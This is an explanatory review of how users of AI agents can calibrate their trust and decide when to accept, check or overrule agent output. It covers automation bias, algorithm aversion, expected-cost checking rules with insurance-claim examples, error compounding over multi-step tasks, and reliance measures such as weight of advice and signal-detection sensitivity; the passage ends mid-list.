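# Trust calibration in users of AI agents: deciding when to accept, check or overrule machine output

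## What calibrated trust is and which decisions it governs

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how reliable the machine is at the task at hand. Researchers first studied it in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in control rooms, where a person monitors an automatic system and must judge when to step in. Users of AI agents now face the same problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and can take actions such as sending a message, filing a form, buying something or deleting a file.

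For example, a pipe under a homeowner's kitchen sink leaks and ruins the floor. The homeowner gives an agent the insurance policy and asks whether it covers the damage. The agent reads the policy, reports that water damage is covered, and offers to file the claim.

The owner now has to decide what to delegate, which actions to approve and which results to accept. The owner could delegate only the reading of the policy, or also the judgement about cover, or the dealings with the insurer as well. One action to approve or refuse is filing the claim, which gives the insurer a description of the leak under the owner's name. The result to accept or reject is the sentence about water damage.

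A user can reasonably make different choices about delegating a task, accepting a report and approving an action. A property owner might let an agent read an insurance policy, accept that the relevant clause is on page 14, and still refuse to let the agent file anything. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Suppose the policy covers a pipe that bursts but not one that has dripped for months, and the agent reports that the damage is covered. If the pipe dripped and the owner accepts the report, they may order repairs that nobody will reimburse. If it burst and they dismiss the report, they give up money the insurer owes them. If they approve a claim form that gives the wrong cause, they have made a false statement to their insurer.

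### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that an AI system will serve their goal when they cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is accepting the output and acting on it, whatever the user says they believe. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI still uses, separates the two because earlier writers had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour alike. Strictly, the review defines trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs, but this section does not need that finer distinction.

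People's reliance on an agent doesn't always match their trust in it, because other things also affect what they do. Lee and See mention workload, confidence in one's own ability, lack of time, and the effort of starting the machine. Someone may read a policy themselves because uploading it to an agent they trust is a nuisance, or go along with an agent they doubt because it is late and the form is due.

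Pilots can respond to an automated alert very differently than a survey of their trust would suggest. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they knew of five other indicators they could consult. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it was safer to leave the engine running.

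Trust still matters a good deal. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors worked through 30 diagnoses each. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned the correct diagnosis, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. In cases where doctor and assistant initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the wrong recommendations when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the correct ones when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. The groups were small, with about 20 doctors in each condition, and the experimenters did not set the doctors' trust levels, so the results are stronger evidence that trust and reliance move together than that one causes the other.

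### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several aspects of the fit between a user's trust and a machine's capability, and calibration is the overall match between the two. A user overtrusts a system when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrusts it when trust falls short. Calibrated trust can therefore be low, as when a user expects little of a poor system.

Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Their trust may happen to be correct for one of the two systems, even though it barely changes with reliability.

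Specificity is whether trust matches the right part of the system and the right occasion. Functional specificity means trusting each function according to its own record. Suppose the insurance agent finds the relevant clause 98 times in 100 but judges correctly whether an exclusion applies only 70 times in 100. An owner who trusts the agent at about 84% for both jobs, the average of the two, checks clause references that hardly need checking and accepts judgements about exclusions that should be checked. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the agent's capability changes over time or between situations. An agent that handles a clean digital policy well may do badly with a crooked scan of an older one.

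A trusting temperament is different from calibrated trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected only 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for others to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine.

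The standard terms for the behaviour that follows from badly matched trust come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a faulty navigation system when they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. With AI output, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which is accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring correct output.

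Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even when a device is highly accurate. Suppose a fault is present in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the sound cases. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, though the device is 99% accurate, and its users will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how this affects the people left supervising it. Users' bad reliance can therefore result from decisions that other people made.

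### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite visible evidence against it.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the first experiment to compare people with and without a computer aid on the same events. She and her colleagues ran it as part of their research on what they called automation bias. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce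 six and gave a wrong prompt on six more.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the screen.

The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89% of responses correct against 84% without it, because correct prompts helped them more often than wrong ones hurt them. People can therefore show automation bias even when they are right to use the machine. The students also underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. They would have appeared distrustful on a questionnaire, yet they followed most of its wrong prompts, so an inflated opinion of the aid doesn't explain their errors. Skitka attributes the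 errors to reduced vigilance, because people rely on the aid to monitor for them.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on forecasting seemed for a while to suggest the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the term to mean people's preference for a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw only their own forecasts with the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own.

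The model was the better choice in every condition of every study, yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts had watched the model beat the human. In three of the four studies that could test it, the drop in choosing the model remained statistically significant when Dietvorst and colleagues excluded everyone else who had seen both. Confidence ratings suggest a reason: seeing the model err consistently lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing a human err, usually by more, mostly left confidence in the human unchanged. Even people who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human.

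In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named the opposite tendency. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

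The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the first guess and the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and then answers 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. On average, participants gave that weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm and a weight of 0.30 to advice labeled as coming from a human.

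The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, people who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Aversion set in after participants saw the model make mistakes, whereas nobody in the weight-guessing task saw the algorithm make any. The alternatives also differed. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice, and people hold on to their own judgement against advice of any kind. When participants could choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the appreciation weakened. The form of the choice seems to matter too. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

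Appreciation in this sense also doesn't prove overreliance. The advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it deserved far more weight than any single guess. People who moved less than halfway towards it were underusing it under either label.

These experiments used number forecasts, and agents do much more varied work, so the findings may not carry over. If they do, the same owner could trust the agent too much and then too little within a month. They might at first give the agent's reading of the policy more weight than a neighbour's, then, after one bad answer about a tax form, go back to their own reading even where the agent's is better.

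### What calibrated trust requires

The owner needs to know how reliable the agent is at judging exclusions in insurance policies, rather than at answering questions in general, and how reliable they are themselves. An agent that gets a quarter of its judgements wrong is a poor adviser to an insurance broker but possibly a good one to somebody who would get half of them wrong alone. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on when people switch automation on and off, traces misuse and disuse partly to wrong estimates of what the automated or the manual option is worth. It also gives a simpler cause, that people sometimes do not notice they have a choice.

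This kind of general knowledge is more useful for deciding what to delegate than for deciding which result to accept. In the diagnosis experiment, the doctors alone were right 74% of the time and the assistant 71%. Those averages gave a doctor almost no guidance when the two disagreed. Discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case, would have helped. The insurance owner might apply it by opening the policy at the clause the agent relied on and reading the exclusions next to it.

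The stakes affect the decision more than the trust. The owner may put the chance that the agent is right at 90% all week, act on that estimate when deciding whether to ring the insurer, and refuse to act on it when deciding whether to sign a repair contract for several thousand pounds. Neither choice shows bad calibration, because the consequences of being wrong have changed while the trust has not.

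### How an agent differs from a single recommendation

Most of the evidence above concerns one recommendation at a time, with a person making the final decision. Researchers have begun to apply the same framework to agents, for example in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. But an agent makes each of the owner's three decisions harder.

Errors accumulate over the many steps an agent takes. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. A user who has watched single steps succeed will tend to overestimate how often the whole task does.

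Many of those steps involve choices the user never sees. At some point between reading the policy and writing the report, the agent chose to call the leak "sudden", although the owner had written only that the pipe leaked. Skitka's students could compare the wrong prompt with accurate gauges on the same screen, but the owner sees a finished sentence about water damage and has to know that the agent made a choice before they can question it.

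Some steps also change things outside the conversation. A wrong answer on a screen does no harm until the owner acts on it. But once the agent has filed the claim, the insurer has a statement about the cause of the leak, and an owner who wants to correct it has to explain why the first version was different.

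## When to accept, check or overrule: the costs and probabilities

The owner of the leaking pipe can accept the agent's report that the policy covers the damage, check it, or overrule it. Each choice has an expected cost: the cost of every possible result, multiplied by its probability and added up. Six quantities determine which choice is cheapest:

- p, the chance that the output is right
- L, the loss from accepting a wrong output
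- c, the cost of checking, in time or money
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the check finds
- f, the chance that the check leads the user to reject a right output
- R, the cost of rejecting a right output

### The rule for checking

A user who accepts without checking loses L whenever the output is wrong. A user who checks always pays c, still loses L when the output is wrong and the check misses the error, and pays R when the output is right but they reject it. On average:

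cost of accepting = (1 − p)L

cost of checking = c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfR

Checking is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)dL > c + pfR

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average, and the right side is the cost of the check. The rule assumes that a user who detects an error can correct it at no further cost.

The figures in the insurance example and the other household examples below are illustrative. Suppose the agent is right about cover 95% of the time. When it is wrong, the owner orders $4,000 of repairs that the insurer will not pay for. Reading the exclusions catches 60% of these errors and takes half an hour, which the owner values at $15. In 5% of the cases where the agent is right, the owner misreads an exclusion and spends $200 on hiring dryers while the repairs wait for the insurer's reply. On average, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $4,000 = $120 of loss and costs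 $15 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $200 = $24.50, so the owner should check.

Suppose the owner finds policy language baffling and would detect only 10% of errors. The same half hour would then prevent only $20 of expected loss, which is less than the check costs. The expected loss from accepting is still $200, so this owner needs a better checker or a smaller possible loss. Suppose a broker charges $60, finds 90% of errors and makes no more false rejections than the owner. Hiring the broker would prevent $180 of expected loss at a total cost of $69.50. The owner could instead order only the first $500 of work until the insurer confirms cover in writing, which would reduce the expected loss to $25.

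The form of the output also affects c and d. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a spectrum from problems where the case contains nothing that would let anyone verify the answer to problems where an explanation makes the answer easy to verify. If the agent gives the page and clause number, the owner can go straight to the exclusions instead of reading forty pages.

Suppose an agent fills in a school trip form and picks the wrong lunch one time in twenty, and the parent puts the harm of a wrong lunch at $5. Even a perfect check would prevent only 25 cents of loss on average, which is less than two minutes of the parent's time is worth. But the same form has a line about allergies, which takes ten seconds to read, and a mistake there could put the child in hospital. The parent should therefore decide whether to check each line separately, rather than make one decision for the whole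 form.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives the closest published version of the rule. Its "verification surplus" is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the net value of correcting it, minus the cost of checking. The formula allows for the cost of redoing the task after finding an error, and for the chance that the worker still gets it wrong. If correcting an error cost the insurance owner $300, the check would prevent $111 of loss instead of $120, which would not change the decision here but would matter for small losses. The formula has no term for rejecting correct outputs, but an older criterion for failure detection, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, counts false alarms by both the human and the machine.

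Huang and colleagues also show that a rational worker may skip checks that an employer would want. Suppose a clerk would bear $400 of a $4,000 mistake. With the same figures as above, checking saves the clerk $12 and costs $24.50, so the employer gets unchecked work even if the clerk's trust is perfectly calibrated. Small differences in skill can also change whether a worker should check. If the clerk bore the full $4,000, checking would be worthwhile for someone who detects 13% of errors but not for someone who detects 12%.

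### When overruling costs less than checking

The owner could also overrule the report straight away, by waiting for the insurer's written decision without reading anything. If waiting costs $200 when the agent was right and nothing when it was wrong, overruling costs pR, or $190 on average, however large the repair bill. With the first set of figures (p = 0.95 and d = 0.6), the best choice changes with the size of the bill:

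| Possible loss | Accept | Check | Overrule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25 | $34.50 | $190 | Accept |
| $4,000 | $200 | $104.50 | $190 | Check |
| $12,000 | $600 | $264.50 | $190 | Overrule |

The owner's best choice changes when the amount at risk reaches about $817, and again at about $8,275. Above the higher amount, the owner should wait rather than check, because the check misses 40% of errors. A report that passes is still wrong about 2% of the time, and with $12,000 at risk, relying on it is worse than waiting.

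Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a similar result for agents that act on stored information. In their example, an agent with a sixty-day-old shipping address can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. As the possible loss grows, the best decision can move from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check. If checking costs too much, it is never the best decision, and the agent should switch directly from proceeding to declining. In a simulated environment, a gate built on this idea had 33.9% lower checking costs than a fixed policy with the same inputs.

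They also rely on an older point from decision theory, that a check has no value if its result couldn't change what the user does. An owner who will replace the rotting floor this week regardless gains nothing by reading the exclusions first.

The best choice depends on the agent's reliability as well as the size of the loss. With $4,000 at stake and d = 0.6, the owner should overrule if p is below about 0.90, check if it is between 0.90 and 0.99, and accept if it is higher. With d = 0.1, checking is never the cheapest choice at any p. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a related two-threshold rule for people or systems that have a cheap check and a costly one. They should accept when the cheap check gives a high score, reject when it gives a low one, and use the costly check only in between. For the owner, the cheap check might be to see whether the quoted clause exists, and the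 costly one to ring a broker.

Overruling can also mean doing the task oneself. For that case, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the lowest confidence at which a user should accept an AI's answer:

minimum confidence = a − λ/(1 + β)

Here a is the user's own accuracy, λ is the effort of doing the task and β is the penalty for a mistake, with λ and β measured against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A user who is always right and whose λ is 0.5 should accept answers at 75% confidence or more if β is 1, and at 95% or more if β is 9. The formula assumes that the AI's stated confidence is accurate and that the user is equally good at every case.

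### When the user and the AI disagree

Sometimes the user has an answer of their own before seeing the AI's. Take a question with two options, such as whether the policy covers the leak, and let q be the user's accuracy. If the user's errors are independent of the AI's, a disagreement can arise in two ways: the AI is right and the user wrong, with probability p(1 − q), or the reverse, with probability q(1 − p). So:

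P(AI right | disagreement) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, this is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. The AI is still more likely to be right, but its chance is lower than its 90% record because the disagreement is some evidence against it.

The formula gives more than one half whenever p is greater than q. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) has a matching rule that workers should switch to the AI's answer when their confidence in the case is no higher than the AI's accuracy. But if an employer penalises visible reliance on AI, workers have a reason to keep their own answer in some cases where switching would make them more accurate.

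The stakes matter here too. Suppose the owner thinks the policy excludes the leak, the agent reports that the policy covers it, and the agent has a 0.79 chance of being right. The owner should wait for the insurer, because waiting costs about $160, while ordering the $4,000 repair has an expected loss of about $820.

Private knowledge can reverse the formula's result, because q should be the user's accuracy on this case, not their average accuracy. Suppose the owner put a bucket under the pipe in March and knows that it dripped for months, while the agent knows only that it leaked. If that fact raises q to 0.97, the chance that the agent is right falls to about 0.22. The true figure is probably even lower, because the agent answered without a fact that decides the question. The owner can tell the agent about the drip and ask again. But feeling sure doesn't raise q by itself. If the owner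 is right only 70% of the time when they feel this certain, the agent still has a 0.79 chance of being right.

Shared errors change the formula in a way that may be surprising. Let s be the chance that the user and the AI are both wrong. On a two-option question they then give the same wrong answer, so these cases never appear as disagreements, and the formula becomes

P(AI right | disagreement) = (1 − q − s) / (2 − p − q − 2s)

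If the user and the AI make errors independently in the example, s is 0.03 and the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is 0.79, as before. If s is 0.08, that probability rises to about 0.92. If the user also makes every mistake that the AI makes, s is 0.10 and the AI is right in every disagreement. The more errors the two share, the more likely it is that the more accurate one is right when they disagree.

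Shared errors make agreement less reassuring, however. Agreement raises the chance that the AI is right from 90% to about 95% if errors are independent, but leaves it at about 89% if s = 0.08. For example, if an owner and an agent both stop reading at a heading that indicates cover for water damage, they will agree and both be wrong. Someone who reads the AI's answer before forming their own is also likely to share its errors.

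The same problem affects a user who asks an agent to check its own work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a checker often has the same information as the worker, and that self-correction can fail to improve an AI's reasoning or even make it worse. On questions with more than two options, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so neither formula applies as it stands.

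### Tasks with many steps

For an agent, p is the chance that the whole task comes out right. If each of N steps succeeds with probability a, the steps are independent and the agent corrects no errors, then

p = a^N

If each step of a task independently has a 99% chance of success, a fifty-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, and the chance falls below half at 69 steps. If a failure loses $4,000, the expected loss is about $1,580 for the fifty-step task, compared with $40 for a single step.

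*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that small improvements in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. A fifty-step task succeeds 78% of the time if each step is 99.5% reliable, and 95% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

Real agents may do better or worse than this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Under a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later withdrew the idea, concluding in 2026 that failure rates fall as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are harder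 than others, the overall rate can appear to fall even though it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help. In an earlier release of METR's data, these runs were evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In a later release, the result depended on which source of human completion times was used.

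Studies of individual steps also give mixed results. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models, which completed 76.3% of short tasks on average and 50.5% of long ones. The paper concludes that success falls faster than independent steps would predict. That holds for one of its models, Qwen3 30B, which completed 22.2% of long tasks against a prediction of 33.0%. But the same calculation for the ten-model average predicts about 34%, well below the actual 50.5%. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems about right, so a user can start from a^N but should not treat it as a forecast.

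An agent's chance of getting through a long task depends heavily on whether anyone catches errors along the way. In an example with invented figures from Wang, Wen and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the task. An agent that never recovers from errors gets through 100 steps without ruining the task about 10% of the time. An agent with a 25% chance of recovering at each step does so about 60% of the time.

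The agents studied were poor at recovering from errors. In 72% of 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover in general.

Checking an agent's work before it finishes can save time when errors are likely to come early. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules a user's checks to minimise the expected time to a correct result. The schedule balances the time spent confirming that nothing is wrong against the time spent finding the first error and waiting for the agent to redo the work. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents at shopping, image editing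 and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The checks along the way saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

The model that Zhou and colleagues tested counts only time, so it treats a wrong item in a shopping cart and a payment to the wrong person as the same kind of error. In the checking rule, the difference between them appears in L. Let H be the full harm of a wrong action, u the cost of undoing it and v the chance that the user notices in time to undo it. Then

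L = vu + (1 − v)H

For an irreversible action v is zero, and L is the full harm.

Suppose an agent tidies a folder of family photographs, and losing them would cost the owner $2,000. If the agent moves the wrong photographs, the owner has a 95% chance of noticing in time and undoing the move for $10; otherwise they are lost. The expected loss from a mistaken move, L, is therefore $109.50. For a permanent deletion, L is $2,000. Suppose also that the agent picks the wrong photographs 2% of the time, and that a $5 check would catch 80% of those mistakes with no false rejections. On average, the check would prevent $1.75 of loss before a move and $32 before a deletion. The owner should therefore let the agent move photographs unchecked but check before it deletes any, even though the agent is equally reliable at both.

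A user can check reversible actions afterwards, and one look at the finished folder may cover two hundred moves. An irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it, because finding the error later won't restore the photographs.

Users may also think an action is reversible when it isn't. Returning an agent to an earlier point can restore its files and notes without recalling a message it has sent. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that with current tools, a restored agent can repeat actions it already completed, including payments. Many actions, such as filing a claim, are only partly reversible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. The checking rule supports this when H is very large, provided the person checking has a reasonable chance of finding an error.

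### How rough the estimates can be

Users rarely know p or d, but rough estimates are often enough. In the first insurance example, checking beats accepting as long as p is below about 0.99 or, with p at 0.95, as long as d is above about 12%. The owner could decide to check after estimating only that the output is wrong at least one time in twenty and that they would spot at least one mistake in five.

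A precise estimate of p matters more when the agent is very reliable and the possible loss is large. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as one that is right 99.9% of the time. If an error would lose $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 with the first agent and $100 with the second. Few users will see enough outcomes to tell the two agents apart. Reducing the possible loss, for example by paying in stages, is usually easier than improving the estimate.

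The decision is also sensitive to d when the user is a weak checker, and people may overestimate how many errors they would catch. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong prompts, and someone clicking through an agent's approval prompts late at night might do no better.

Questions with a low p also tend to have a low d. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on AI for harder tasks, even where it is less accurate, and scrutinise it less as tasks become more complex. Suppose half of an owner's questions are easy, with p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.91 and d = 0.3. The averages are 0.95 and 0.6, as in the first example, but a check now prevents $72 of loss on average instead of $120. On the easy questions, checking is still slightly cheaper than accepting. On the hard ones, accepting costs $360, checking about $276 and waiting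 for the insurer $182, so the owner should wait.

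## Measuring whether a user accepts the right outputs

The rule for checking depends on how many wrong outputs a user catches and how many right ones they reject by mistake. To measure both, a researcher has to record whether each output was right and what the user did with it. There are four possible results:

| | User accepts | User overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
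| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct overruling |

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about insurance policies and gets 90 right. Two users, Ann and Ben, each accept 90 of the answers. Ann picks the ten she overrules at random, so on average nine of those ten are right. Ben reads the policy exclusions before deciding, and eight of the ten he overrules are wrong.

| | Right, accepted | Right, overruled | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, overruled |
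|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Their acceptance rates are identical. Both might also estimate the agent's reliability at 90%, which would be perfectly calibrated. But Ann accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so her acceptance is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Ben accepts about 98% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. In the checking rule's terms, Ben's d is 0.8 and his f is about 0.02, while Ann's are both 0.1.

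The share of correct decisions does separate them, at 82% for Ann and 96% for Ben. But Ann could raise her score to 90% by accepting everything, even though she would then catch no errors. Something similar can happen in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them recognise it.

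*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Overreliance alone is a poor measure of whether users accept the right outputs, because a user who overrules every output gets a perfect score.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a user can move part of the way towards the agent's figure. Psychologists study this in judge–advisor experiments, such as Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing task. They usually measure it, as in that task, by the weight of advice, which is how far the person's estimate moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

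Suppose Ann expects the floor repairs to cost $3,000, the agent estimates $5,000, and she settles on $4,500. Her weight of advice is 0.75. If the true cost is $5,000, she has cut her error from $2,000 to $500. If the true cost is $3,200, she has increased her error from $200 to $1,300. The weight is the same in both cases because it depends only on how far she moved toward the agent's estimate.

A researcher can compare her weight with the best one. If both sets of estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

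best weight = U² / (U² + A²)

where U and A are the typical sizes of the user's and the agent's errors. If Ann is typically off by $1,000 and the agent by $500, she should give its advice a weight of 0.8. Her average could match that even if she moved just as far towards bad advice as towards good, so the researcher also has to compare the weights she gives to each.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

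A user who accepts a right answer may simply have had the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for the user's answer before and after the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right

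relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a third user, Cara, answers 100 two-option questions with advice from an agent. She is right 70% of the time on her own, the agent is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, she starts with a wrong answer and gets right advice on 27 questions, and starts with a right answer and gets wrong advice on seven. If she switches to the agent's answer in 18 of the 27 cases, her relative AI reliance is 67%. If she keeps her own answer in five of the seven, her relative self-reliance is 71%.

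The two figures need to be read together, because a user who never switches scores 0% and 100%, and always switching reverses the scores. An intervention can also raise one and lower the other, as example-based explanations did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). If a user switches at random, the two figures add up to about 100%, so any excess over 100%, which is 38 points for Cara, roughly measures how well the user tells right outputs from wrong ones.

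Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When participants saw advice without explanations, they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. They had little basis for judging the advice, since their first answers were right only 55.5% of the time.

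The measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They therefore miss errors that the user and the AI both made. In the example, Cara accepts five wrong answers, but the measures count only the two where the agent changed her mind and leave out the three where she had already made the same mistake.

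### Sensitivity and response threshold

Signal detection theory gives one measure of how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones and another of how readily they accept outputs in general. It assumes that outputs vary in how convincing they look to the user, who accepts those that look convincing enough. Right outputs look more convincing on average, but some wrong outputs look more convincing than some right ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations within each group. The response threshold, c, is how convincing an output must look for the user to accept it, measured from midway between the two averages.

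Let H be the share of right outputs that the user accepts and F the share of wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative c means the user accepts readily. Ann's d′ is 0 and her c is −1.28. Ben's d′ is 2.85 and his c is −0.58.

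The best threshold depends on the costs. With p, L and R as in the checking rule, and assuming the user decides only by how convincing the output looks, it is

best c = ln[(1 − p)L / pR] / d′

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs $4,000 and rejecting a right one costs $200. Ben's two errors of each kind cost him $8,400 over the 100 questions. His best threshold is 0.28, much stricter than the one he uses. With that threshold, and no improvement in his ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, he would accept about 79 answers and reject 11 right ones. He would accept a wrong answer in fewer than half of such sets of 100 questions, and his total cost would average about $4,000 per set.

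Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied a signal detection model to ten datasets, including ones on medical diagnoses, deepfake videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Berger and colleagues concluded that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also relied on the AI too little.

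A reliable agent makes d′ hard to estimate because it produces few wrong outputs. If Ben had accepted one wrong answer instead of two, his d′ would be 3.3, and with three it would be 2.5. If he had accepted none, the formula would give infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs. This keeps d′ finite but doesn't make the estimate more certain. Researchers can include more wrong outputs, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people may treat an AI that is wrong half the time differently from one that is rarely wrong.

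### Following the AI too often or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure both problems by what they cost the user. They define a user's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user follows the AI, and then compare four average scores:

- B, the user's actual score
- R₀, the score from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better
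- R, the score of an ideal user who follows whichever is more likely to be right in each case
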